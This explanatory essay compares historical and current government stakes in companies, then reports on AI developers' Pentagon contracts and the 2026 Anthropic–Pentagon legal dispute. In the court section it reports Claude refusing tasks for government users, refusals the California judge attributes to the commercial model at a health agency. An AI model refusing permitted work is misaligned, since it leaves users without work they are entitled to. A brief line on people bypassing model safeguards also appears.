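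Under the agreement of 20 May 1914, the government paid £2.2 million, which The Spectator (1914) breaks down into £2 million of ordinary shares, £1,000 of preference shares and £199,000 of debentures (loans to the company). Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* puts the government's majority at 53%, while Iran Chamber Society's *History of Iran* puts it at 51%.

The Admiralty signed a long-term contract for fuel oil on the same day, at a price the government kept secret. The contract entitled the navy to oil, while buying the shares gave the company the money to produce it and stopped anyone else from buying control. The shares also protected the government a little against overpaying. If the navy overpaid by £100,000 in a year and the company distributed the extra as dividends, about half would come back to the Treasury.

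On paper, the government had broad control rights. It appointed two directors who could veto any decision of the board or its committees. One represented the Admiralty, and according to Hansard (1922), they took instructions from the Admiralty or the Treasury, depending on the subject. Any director who objected to a veto could appeal, but only to the same two departments.

In a letter to the company, which the government did not publish until 1929, the Treasury promised to use the veto only on matters of general policy. It gave four examples:

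- company activities that affected foreign, naval or military policy
- a sale of the company or a change in its status
- new oilfields and the sites of wells
- sales to foreigners, or unusually long contracts with others, that might endanger the navy's supply

The Treasury promised to keep any interference in ordinary business to the minimum these aims required, but refused to make the promise binding.

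Histories of the company generally report that the directors never used the veto. It may still have had an effect, because managers who knew about it could avoid proposing anything the government would block. But the government was reluctant to use its position. When oil companies raised petrol prices in 1929, critics wanted the government, which owned more than half of Anglo-Persian, to force the company to cut its prices. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, declined and cited the 1914 assurance. According to Hansard (1929), one MP then complained that Britain was "absolutely at the mercy of some outside bodies" for its petrol.

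Parliament learned little about its investment. In 1918 an MP pointed out that ministers had made no statement on the company since 1914, and the chancellor referred him to its annual reports (Hansard, 1918).

The Persian supply became valuable once war broke out, as Henry (2021) stresses in *Petroleum Politics and Persuasion*, but by late 1916 the company was meeting only about a fifth of the navy's oil needs, and most of the Allies' oil came from the United States. The 1914 purchase is better evidence for securing a supplier early than for relying on ownership instead of several suppliers.

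### What Britain still owned in 1951

Anglo-Persian worked its wells in Persia under a concession that paid the Persian government 16% of net profits. In 1932 Persia cancelled the concession. The New Zealand Herald's *Persia and Oil* (1932) argued that keeping the concession mattered as much as it had in 1914, because the navy relied on oil even more heavily. The two sides agreed a new concession in 1933, but after the Second World War Iranians increasingly resented its terms. The British government was collecting far more from the company in tax than Iran received in royalties.

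In March 1951 the Iranian parliament voted to nationalise the oil industry. Mohammad Mossadegh, who had led the campaign, became prime minister a few weeks later, and by October the company's British staff had left Abadan, the largest oil refinery in the world. The British government still had its two directors and its shares, but the shares were in a British-registered company that no longer had its most important oilfields.

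Britain considered sending troops, but the United States opposed this. Britain instead organised a boycott of Iranian oil and took its case to the International Court of Justice, but in 1952 the court ruled that it had no jurisdiction. In 1953 American and British intelligence helped overthrow Mossadegh, and the following year a group of Western companies took over running Iran's oil. Anglo-Persian, by then called British Petroleum, received a 40% share of the group.

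Britain could have tried all of these measures for the company without owning shares in it. Its ownership probably made a settlement harder, because Iranians had good reason to see the company as part of the British state, and the British government stood to lose money from any compromise.

### Intel and the American portfolio

In August 2025 President Trump called on Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later Trump announced that the government would take about 10% of the company. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Trump said he had suggested the stake and Tan had agreed.

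Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its filing to the stock market regulator, describes government payments of $8.87 billion, most of which the government had already promised. Of this, $5.7 billion was unpaid grant money under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. The other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at an average of $20.47 each, below the market price.

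CHIPS grants usually came with conditions, such as payment only after a company had reached construction milestones. The deal released Intel from its obligations under the main grant agreement as far as the law allowed. The government therefore gave up a contract that specified what Intel had to build and received a claim on Intel's value. This made sense as an investment but was an odd way to gain influence.

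The government's Intel shares came with few control rights. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* notes that the government has no board seat and no special right to information. The government must normally vote as Intel's board recommends, but it can vote freely if a proposal would breach the agreement or seriously damage its relationship with Intel.

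One part of the deal does influence Intel's strategy. The government also received warrants that let it buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each within five years, but only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%.

These warrants are worth more when Intel's share price is higher. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, the government's holding was worth as much as $61 billion in 2026 before falling to about $41 billion by late October. If the later figure covers all 433.3 million shares, each was worth about $95. If Intel had sold the factories at that share price, the government could have bought 240.5 million shares for $75 less than each was worth. That would have transferred about $18 billion from Intel's other shareholders to the government, so the warrants strongly discourage a sale.

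The U.S. government's stake in Intel has done extremely well as an investment. But its purpose was to secure a supply of advanced American chips, which a higher share price does not guarantee. The stake may have helped by reassuring other investors that Washington would not let Intel fail. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel a few weeks after the government did.

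The administration has also used very different arrangements.

| Company | Stake | Rights | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% of shares, plus warrants | Financial gain; votes with the board on most matters | Keep advanced chip manufacturing in the United States |
| US Steel | One golden share, with no claim on profits | Veto over moving headquarters or production abroad, cutting promised investment and some plant closures; choice of one director | Let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company without losing American production |
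| MP Materials | $400 million of preferred stock plus a ten-year warrant, about 15% if converted | Financial gain; separate contracts guarantee a minimum price and buy the company's magnets | Make rare-earth magnets without depending on China |

The government soon used its golden share in US Steel to change a business decision. According to press reports in September 2025, the company planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it that the president would use his veto. The golden share has no financial value, but it gave the government more say over that plant than billions of dollars of Intel stock gave it over Intel's factories.

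Much of the strategic benefit of the Pentagon's deal with MP Materials comes from the contracts. The minimum price would protect the company from a flood of Chinese supply even if the Pentagon owned no shares. The shares mainly let taxpayers profit if public support makes the company valuable.

By late October 2026 the administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or warrants, worth about $30 billion by the Council on Foreign Relations' count. Mint quotes Jonathan Hillman of the Council as saying that Washington has many dealmakers and no chief investment officer. The legal authority for many of the deals is untested. Congress approved the 2008 bank rescues, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told CBS News that lawmakers had not approved these stakes. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and DeHaven expects them to investigate.

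### Proposals to take stakes in AI developers

The idea of a public stake in AI companies came partly from the companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been discussing it with White House officials for more than a year before it became public. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that could pay dividends to American households. On 5 June 2026 Trump confirmed the talks and said that the public could become "a partner with the companies". His officials disagreed about where to put the shares. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, which the state would own.

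The Financial Times reported in early July that Altman was suggesting a 5% public stake in each leading developer (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wanted ten times as much. His bill of 18 June, which has almost no chance of passing, would impose a one-time tax on the largest AI companies, payable to a public fund in stock equal to half their equity. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from AI, so that the public got a share of the AI part. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and that a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. A seven-member commission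 would use the fund's votes to block decisions it considered harmful.

| | OpenAI's reported idea | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Public share of each company | 5% | 50% |
| How the government gets it | Companies donate shares | Compulsory tax paid in shares |
| Main right | Share of profits and growth | Share of profits and growth, plus votes to block decisions |
| Status in early December 2026 | No deal announced | Introduced, not passed |

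In an interview on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the AI laboratories, but when asked about taking shares in them he replied, "I might." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) also reports his claim that the government had made about $60 billion on its Intel stake. That figure was roughly the peak value of the whole holding, including the $8.9 billion the government paid for it.

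Trump has since turned to Nvidia. In late November he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" to take a stake, and on 1 December the news site Semafor reported that White House officials considered the idea serious. Trump had not raised it with the company. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* points out that Nvidia has no federal grants comparable to Intel's that the government could convert into shares. Bessent argued that the company did not need government help, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026), and Trump worried about accusations of insider trading.

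### Would shares add anything to laws and contracts?

The US government already has influence over Nvidia without owning a stake in it. It takes a cut of some of the company's chip sales, which is effectively a cash-flow right. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down over a scandal that raised national-security questions. Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says* reports that the board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump intervened personally and senior officials gave assurances that his return posed no security risk. Few shareholders of any size could have influenced the board that much.

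A 5% stake in OpenAI would give a government little additional control. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints its board, so an ordinary shareholder has limited power. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of the directors. Even a majority shareholder might need to change such arrangements before it could control the company. Sanders seems to have anticipated this problem, because in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* he also asked for equal representation on each company's board.

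A board seat could be more useful than the shares. The government's directors at Anglo-Persian belonged to every committee of the board, so the government could learn of plans before the company acted on them. A government director at an AI developer might hear about a dangerous capability or a stolen model months before the public did. A law requiring developers to report such things would provide much of the same information and would cover every developer. But a director could also ask follow-up questions, and would hear about matters that lawmakers had not anticipated.

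A golden share could also provide a clearer legal basis for a veto. The Commerce Department relied on contested export powers when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. If a developer's own articles gave the government a veto over releases, the company could not easily argue that the government lacked the authority. The veto could also cover a sale to foreign owners or a move abroad. OpenAI's idea, as press reports describe it, includes no such veto.

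A government can't make researchers do a particular piece of work by holding shares or a veto. Britain got its oil through the supply contract, and a government that wants a model for its armed forces would also need a contract, unless it was prepared to seize the company. Buying shares can help when the supplier would otherwise run out of money, as Anglo-Persian might have, but donated shares bring the developer no cash. Fortune (2026) argues that paying for a stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year would amount to a bailout.

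The best reason for a government to take a small stake is money. If AI companies become as valuable as their investors hope, the public would share in the gains without the government running anything. Taxes could achieve something similar, but Congress would have to pass them, and companies can often reduce their taxable profits. But shares lose value if the boom ends. Sanders's office claims that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. The government would not have paid for its shares, but the fund and its annual payments would still shrink.

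The main objection is that the government would profit from companies it is supposed to regulate. Suppose it owns 5% of a developer worth $1 trillion, and a regulator is considering a safety rule that would cut the company's value by a tenth. The government would lose $5 billion on its shares, which is less than a thousandth of annual federal spending and would barely affect the budget. The political damage could be greater, especially if millions of households received dividends or a president had boasted about the gains. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) similarly argues that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion and would give the government a reason to help the company grow.

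This problem would be most severe for Sanders's fund. Its commission could vote to slow AI down to protect the public, but that might reduce everyone's payment.

DeHaven worries that a government that owns part of one company may treat its rivals worse. Taking the same 5% stake in every leading developer would reduce that risk, but it would give the government more reason to side with those developers as a group against smaller firms and critics who want tighter rules. Trump also personally owns Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, according to his financial disclosures. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

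A government stake would also concern foreign customers. Intel earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and it warned investors that having the US government as a major shareholder could bring new restrictions in other countries. AI developers sell to foreign businesses and ministries that already worry about Washington cutting off their access. A passive 5% stake would barely change Washington's ability to do so, but the developer would find it harder to convince those customers that it was independent.

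## How did AI developers become national-security suppliers?

The US government got AI for its armed forces and intelligence agencies by signing contracts with developers, not by buying shares in them. A few years before they signed, the leading developers had not wanted such contracts. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google left the project after what Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) calls a damaging internal fight, and then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. OpenAI's rules also prohibited military use. By July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had Pentagon contracts.

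### How the rules changed

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That week the company removed the second phrase without announcing it, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). OpenAI first said it wanted a clearer page, then added that it hoped to pursue some "national security use cases", such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, thought the new wording would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development, narrowly defined.

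In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board. He is a retired general who until that February had run the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. OpenAI put him on the board's safety and security committee and said he would help protect its supercomputers and model weights (OpenAI, 2024). That reason is plausible, since foreign intelligence services would like to steal the weights. The appointment also gave the company a director whom the agencies knew well.

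Anthropic kept its general rules and wrote exceptions into particular contracts. *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes the first of these exceptions, which then covered only models in one of the lower tiers of the company's risk scale.

In October 2024 President Biden signed a memorandum telling defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI announced military arrangements within six weeks. In February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI uses it had promised to avoid.

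| Date | Arrangement | What it allowed | What stayed off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI's new usage policy | Military work that did not involve weapons or injury | Developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property |
| June 2024 | Anthropic's exceptions | Lawful foreign intelligence analysis by selected agencies | Designing or using weapons, disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations |
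| November 2024 | Meta's Llama models for defence agencies and their contractors | A wide range of work, including planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses | No specific military use named in the announcement, which called for respect for international law |
| November 2024 | Anthropic with Palantir and Amazon | Analysing data and reviewing documents on secret networks | Anthropic's weapons ban still applied; officials kept the power to decide |
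| December 2024 | OpenAI with the arms maker Anduril | Detecting, assessing and responding to drones and other aircraft | Anything beyond air defence, at least at first |
| February 2025 | Google's revised principles | Weapons and surveillance work no longer ruled out | A general commitment to international law and human rights |

Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, ran Claude inside its own software on Amazon's cloud, in an environment the Pentagon had cleared for secret data. In its announcement, Palantir promised faster intelligence analysis for officials making urgent decisions. Anthropic therefore supplied its model to these users through two other companies, Palantir and Amazon.

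Meta's arrangement gave the government more independence. Clegg (2024), writing for Meta in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, said that contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Scale AI were adapting Llama themselves. Anyone can download Llama's weights, so Meta could not switch off a copy on a military computer, though it could decline to release a better model.

The Anduril deal came closest to weapons. The announcement, carried in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), describes systems that would respond to "potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), the companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drones. OpenAI maintained that shooting down drones did not break its ban on harming others.

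### The contracts of July 2025

Ordinary commercial models often refuse to discuss classified documents, so developers began to build versions for government. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, which it had trained to refuse classified material less often. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reports that Anthropic developed it specifically for the intelligence agencies but still restricted domestic surveillance. OpenAI's policy prohibited only "unauthorized" monitoring of individuals, which may allow legal monitoring.

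On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. It wanted the companies to build AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, for combat, intelligence and office work.

The contracts became public only after a lawsuit. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and to exchange information with the department. AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* quotes a further duty to forecast the risks of coming models so that the department could "avoid strategic surprise". The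 government was buying forecasts that its own staff could not supply.

Before 1914, Vickers had no say over how a navy used the guns it had bought. An AI developer can restrict how a customer uses its model through contract terms and by training the model to refuse some requests. Anthropic says its Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon later tried to reduce the refusals too. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) found a contract document calling for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security. OpenAI says this was a draft and it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The government blacked out the entire corresponding passage in the agreement OpenAI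 signed on 27 February 2026, so outsiders cannot determine what the company accepted. OpenAI's own account does confirm that the department asked for minimal refusal rates.

### How much the money mattered

The $200 million was a ceiling. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) notes that the four companies would compete for individual orders, and the Pentagon initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI. The table below assumes that each company received the full amount over two years, or $100 million a year. Its revenue figures come from company statements and press reports.

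| Company | Annual revenue around July 2025 | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $350 billion (2024) | 0.03% |
| OpenAI | about $10 billion | 1% |
| Anthropic | about $4 billion | 2.5% |
| xAI | about $0.5 billion (forecast for 2025) | 20% |

The contract could have mattered to xAI, but it was a tiny share of the other companies' revenue and soon became a smaller one. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year in February 2026 and over $47 billion by May. At the May rate, the contract would bring in about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue. The only other federal contract with Anthropic they found in the public spending database was worth $18,960, though sales through Palantir and Amazon probably don't show up there.

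Vickers's factories stood idle when the War Office stopped ordering, but Anthropic could lose its Pentagon contract with little effect on its revenue. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, admitted that his department had been "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's. This suggests that the Pentagon depended on Anthropic much more than Anthropic depended on the Pentagon's money. The government's hold over developers comes mainly from its power to restrict their exports, regulate them and frighten their other customers. Harris and Cho note, for example, that some defence contractors stopped using Claude after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a security risk in 2026.

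### Why the companies changed their minds

Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, read OpenAI's 2024 policy rewrite as a way into a lucrative market. The first contracts were small, but a prototype can lead to much larger orders, and clearance for secret work may reassure customers such as banks and hospitals. xAI treated its contract as a sales opportunity, announcing it alongside products that the government could buy, as Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reports. But Anthropic risked its own contract to keep two restrictions, so revenue can't have been its main reason for working with the Pentagon.

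Some critics suspect that the companies wanted protection from regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that companies and politicians use the race with China to resist safety rules. His examples include March 2025 submissions to the White House, in which OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. OpenAI also asked for relief from state AI laws and for help steering allied countries away from Chinese models, which would have hurt its rivals.

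Both companies had changed their military policies before writing those submissions. The timing fits Meta better. In 2024 Washington was debating whether downloadable models helped China, and three days before Clegg's announcement Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a tool on Llama. Offering the same model to American forces was an obvious reply. The explanation fits Anthropic worst, since the company opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation but still supplied the Pentagon.

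Most of the companies' statements from late 2024 onwards mention China. Clegg wrote that other nations were racing to develop open models of their own, and Google's leaders said that democracies should lead in AI. Google dropped its pledge about two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. But OpenAI did not mention China when it explained its change of policy in January 2024, or when it appointed Nakasone. Such statements are also easy to make. Anthropic says it went further and gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off Chinese-controlled customers, which is more than its Pentagon contract could have paid.

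Abiri doubts that dropping safeguards to stay ahead of China is worthwhile. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a lead gained this way may not last. This is a good objection to the policy, but its supporters may be sincere even if they are mistaken.

Government pressure explains little of why the companies entered the market in 2024. Officials invited them in, none reported a threat, and they seem to have joined willingly, for different mixtures of reasons. Pressure over the terms came later. By 2026 the defence department was insisting on terms that allowed any lawful use. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator writing to the defence secretary, cites reports that officials hoped new deals with other companies would push Anthropic to give way.

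### What staff could still stop

Employees objected again, with less success. Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter against military contracts in 2024, and some OpenAI staff questioned the Anduril deal on internal message boards. In late April 2026, hundreds of Google employees urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. They argued that because the work was secret, their technology could do harm without their knowledge, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). That same week, the Pentagon announced that Google had agreed to do classified work.

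Competition explains part of the change since 2018, because a company that refuses the work now leaves it to a rival with a similar model. Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024, it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with Israel. The successful 2018 protest ended only Google's involvement in Project Maven. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and Palantir's Maven Smart System later ran on Claude.

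### Classified networks in late 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its secret and top-secret networks: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. The department said the agreements allowed "lawful operational use" but did not publish the terms. OpenAI says its agreement excludes mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, while The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, reads the wording as permitting anything the government considers legal. A source told the Los Angeles Times that Nvidia's deal covers its models, not its chips. Warren pointed out that Reflection had not yet released a model publicly, and Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* notes that Reflection's backers include a venture fund where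 Donald Trump Jr. is a partner.

The eight suppliers offer limited choice because only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were training models near the frontier. Most of the others mainly sell computing or access to other companies' models.

Newer suppliers said the military now cleared them for classified work in under three months, down from 18 months or more. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that on 31 August ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. More than 1.3 million people in the department had used the portal by May.

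In September Michael said that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He claimed that military users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. But in the spring, Pentagon staff and contractors had told Reuters that they thought Claude was better and were reluctant to give it up. One official told Vincent that they still paid for Claude at home, where they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, mostly because those systems lacked features such as agents.

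If the department met its target, replacing its main supplier took about seven months, which is quick for weapons buying. Ukraine, by contrast, has relied on Starlink since 2022. The Pentagon could switch only because other developers had comparable models and were willing to accept its terms.

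## What happens when a developer and its government disagree?

The Pentagon moved its classified work off Claude because it and Anthropic could not agree on two restrictions in a contract. The dispute led to two lawsuits, which made public the kind of emails and sworn statements that companies and governments normally keep private. Many of them appear in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which also sets out the undisputed facts.

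### From a contract clause to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's rules for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations, and the company agreed to remove most of the remaining limits. It kept two, barring the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision.

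On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The press began to report on the negotiations, and Amodei argued in an essay and an interview for firm limits on both uses. When the two men met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other suppliers, and that none of them would ever have a veto over it.

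He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and everyone connected with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, because the label treats a company as a danger to national security and the act would have treated Anthropic as essential.

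On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth went further and barred any company that did business with the military from commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence.

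Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but the two sides never reached a deal.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon had good reasons to object to the clause. The words "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapon" leave room for argument, and an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier's lawyers to settle it. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. The law already limits what the military may do, and voters can remove the officials who run it but not the directors of Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology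 creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. In a statement carried by the radio station WFMD, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, argued more narrowly that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if it builds them into sensitive systems.

Anthropic argued that it knew the limits of its product better than the customer did. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. The department had accepted both restrictions for two years, during which it gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Amodei also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

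Both arguments have a gap. The Pentagon's argument explains why it might stop buying Claude, but not why a catering company with an army contract should have to stop using it. Anthropic's argument about reliability would no longer apply once models improved, but the company also told the court that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". So Anthropic was partly claiming a say in how the government uses even a capable model, which is what Hegseth objected to.

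### Why the courts disagreed

Hegseth had made two designations under separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended one designation later that month. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other during the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in a war.

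| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code, from a 2010 provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data or other manipulation |
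| Must the company mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic should have had notice and a hearing first | Yes, prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Permanently blocked that designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Left the other designation in force |

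The Pentagon's original case was mostly technical. A four-page memo by Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic's chief science officer and the head of its public-sector business testified, without contradiction, that the company can't alter a deployed model, shut it down or see what the military types into it, and that the department tests every new model before using it. The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. Its remaining argument was a loss of trust, which Michael's memo had tied to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the administration wanted to make a public example of a critic.

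Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026; "Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department), reached the opposite result for different reasons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports his holding that training a model to refuse tasks is a way of manipulating it. The law applies to what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motive. According to the conservative site RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions".

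MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his main worry, that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". He cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Lin had looked at what seem to be the same incidents and found little in them to support the worry. The refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude at a health agency, and Anthropic fixed the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor, and Amodei had then told the Pentagon he had no objection.

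The two courts' readings of the law are compatible because the statutes use different words, but their findings about motive conflict because they explain the same decisions by the same officials in the same week. Lin's finding on motive seems better supported. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael's memo listed the company's statements to the press as a reason for the designation. But the government had a reasonable reply, since Amodei had long campaigned for AI safety and officials acted only after he refused the clause.

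Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. ruling. She thought that Congress meant the 2018 law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that contractors must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former senior officials supported the petition, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed because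 the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had announced no decision by late November.

It is unclear how far the surviving designation reaches. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's note from October, points out that the department had not yet posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) predicts case-by-case disputes over whether a contractor may use Claude for its office work.

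### Control over releases

In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models because it considered them too sensitive for foreigners to use. This was nearly the opposite of the Pentagon's earlier objection that the company was too unreliable to supply the military. Harris and Cho describe how Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners in April, because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On 9 June the company released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders, in collaboration with the government, and a safer version, Fable 5, to the public. The Commerce Department's order came three days later and lasted until 30 June.

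There were doubts about whether export law covered such access, and the order did not fit the problem that reportedly prompted it. Barring foreigners would not have stopped people from bypassing the models' safeguards, because Americans could have used the same method. A ban on foreign users makes more sense if officials feared foreign spies or hackers in particular. It is also unclear what changed in the 18 days before the department withdrew the order.

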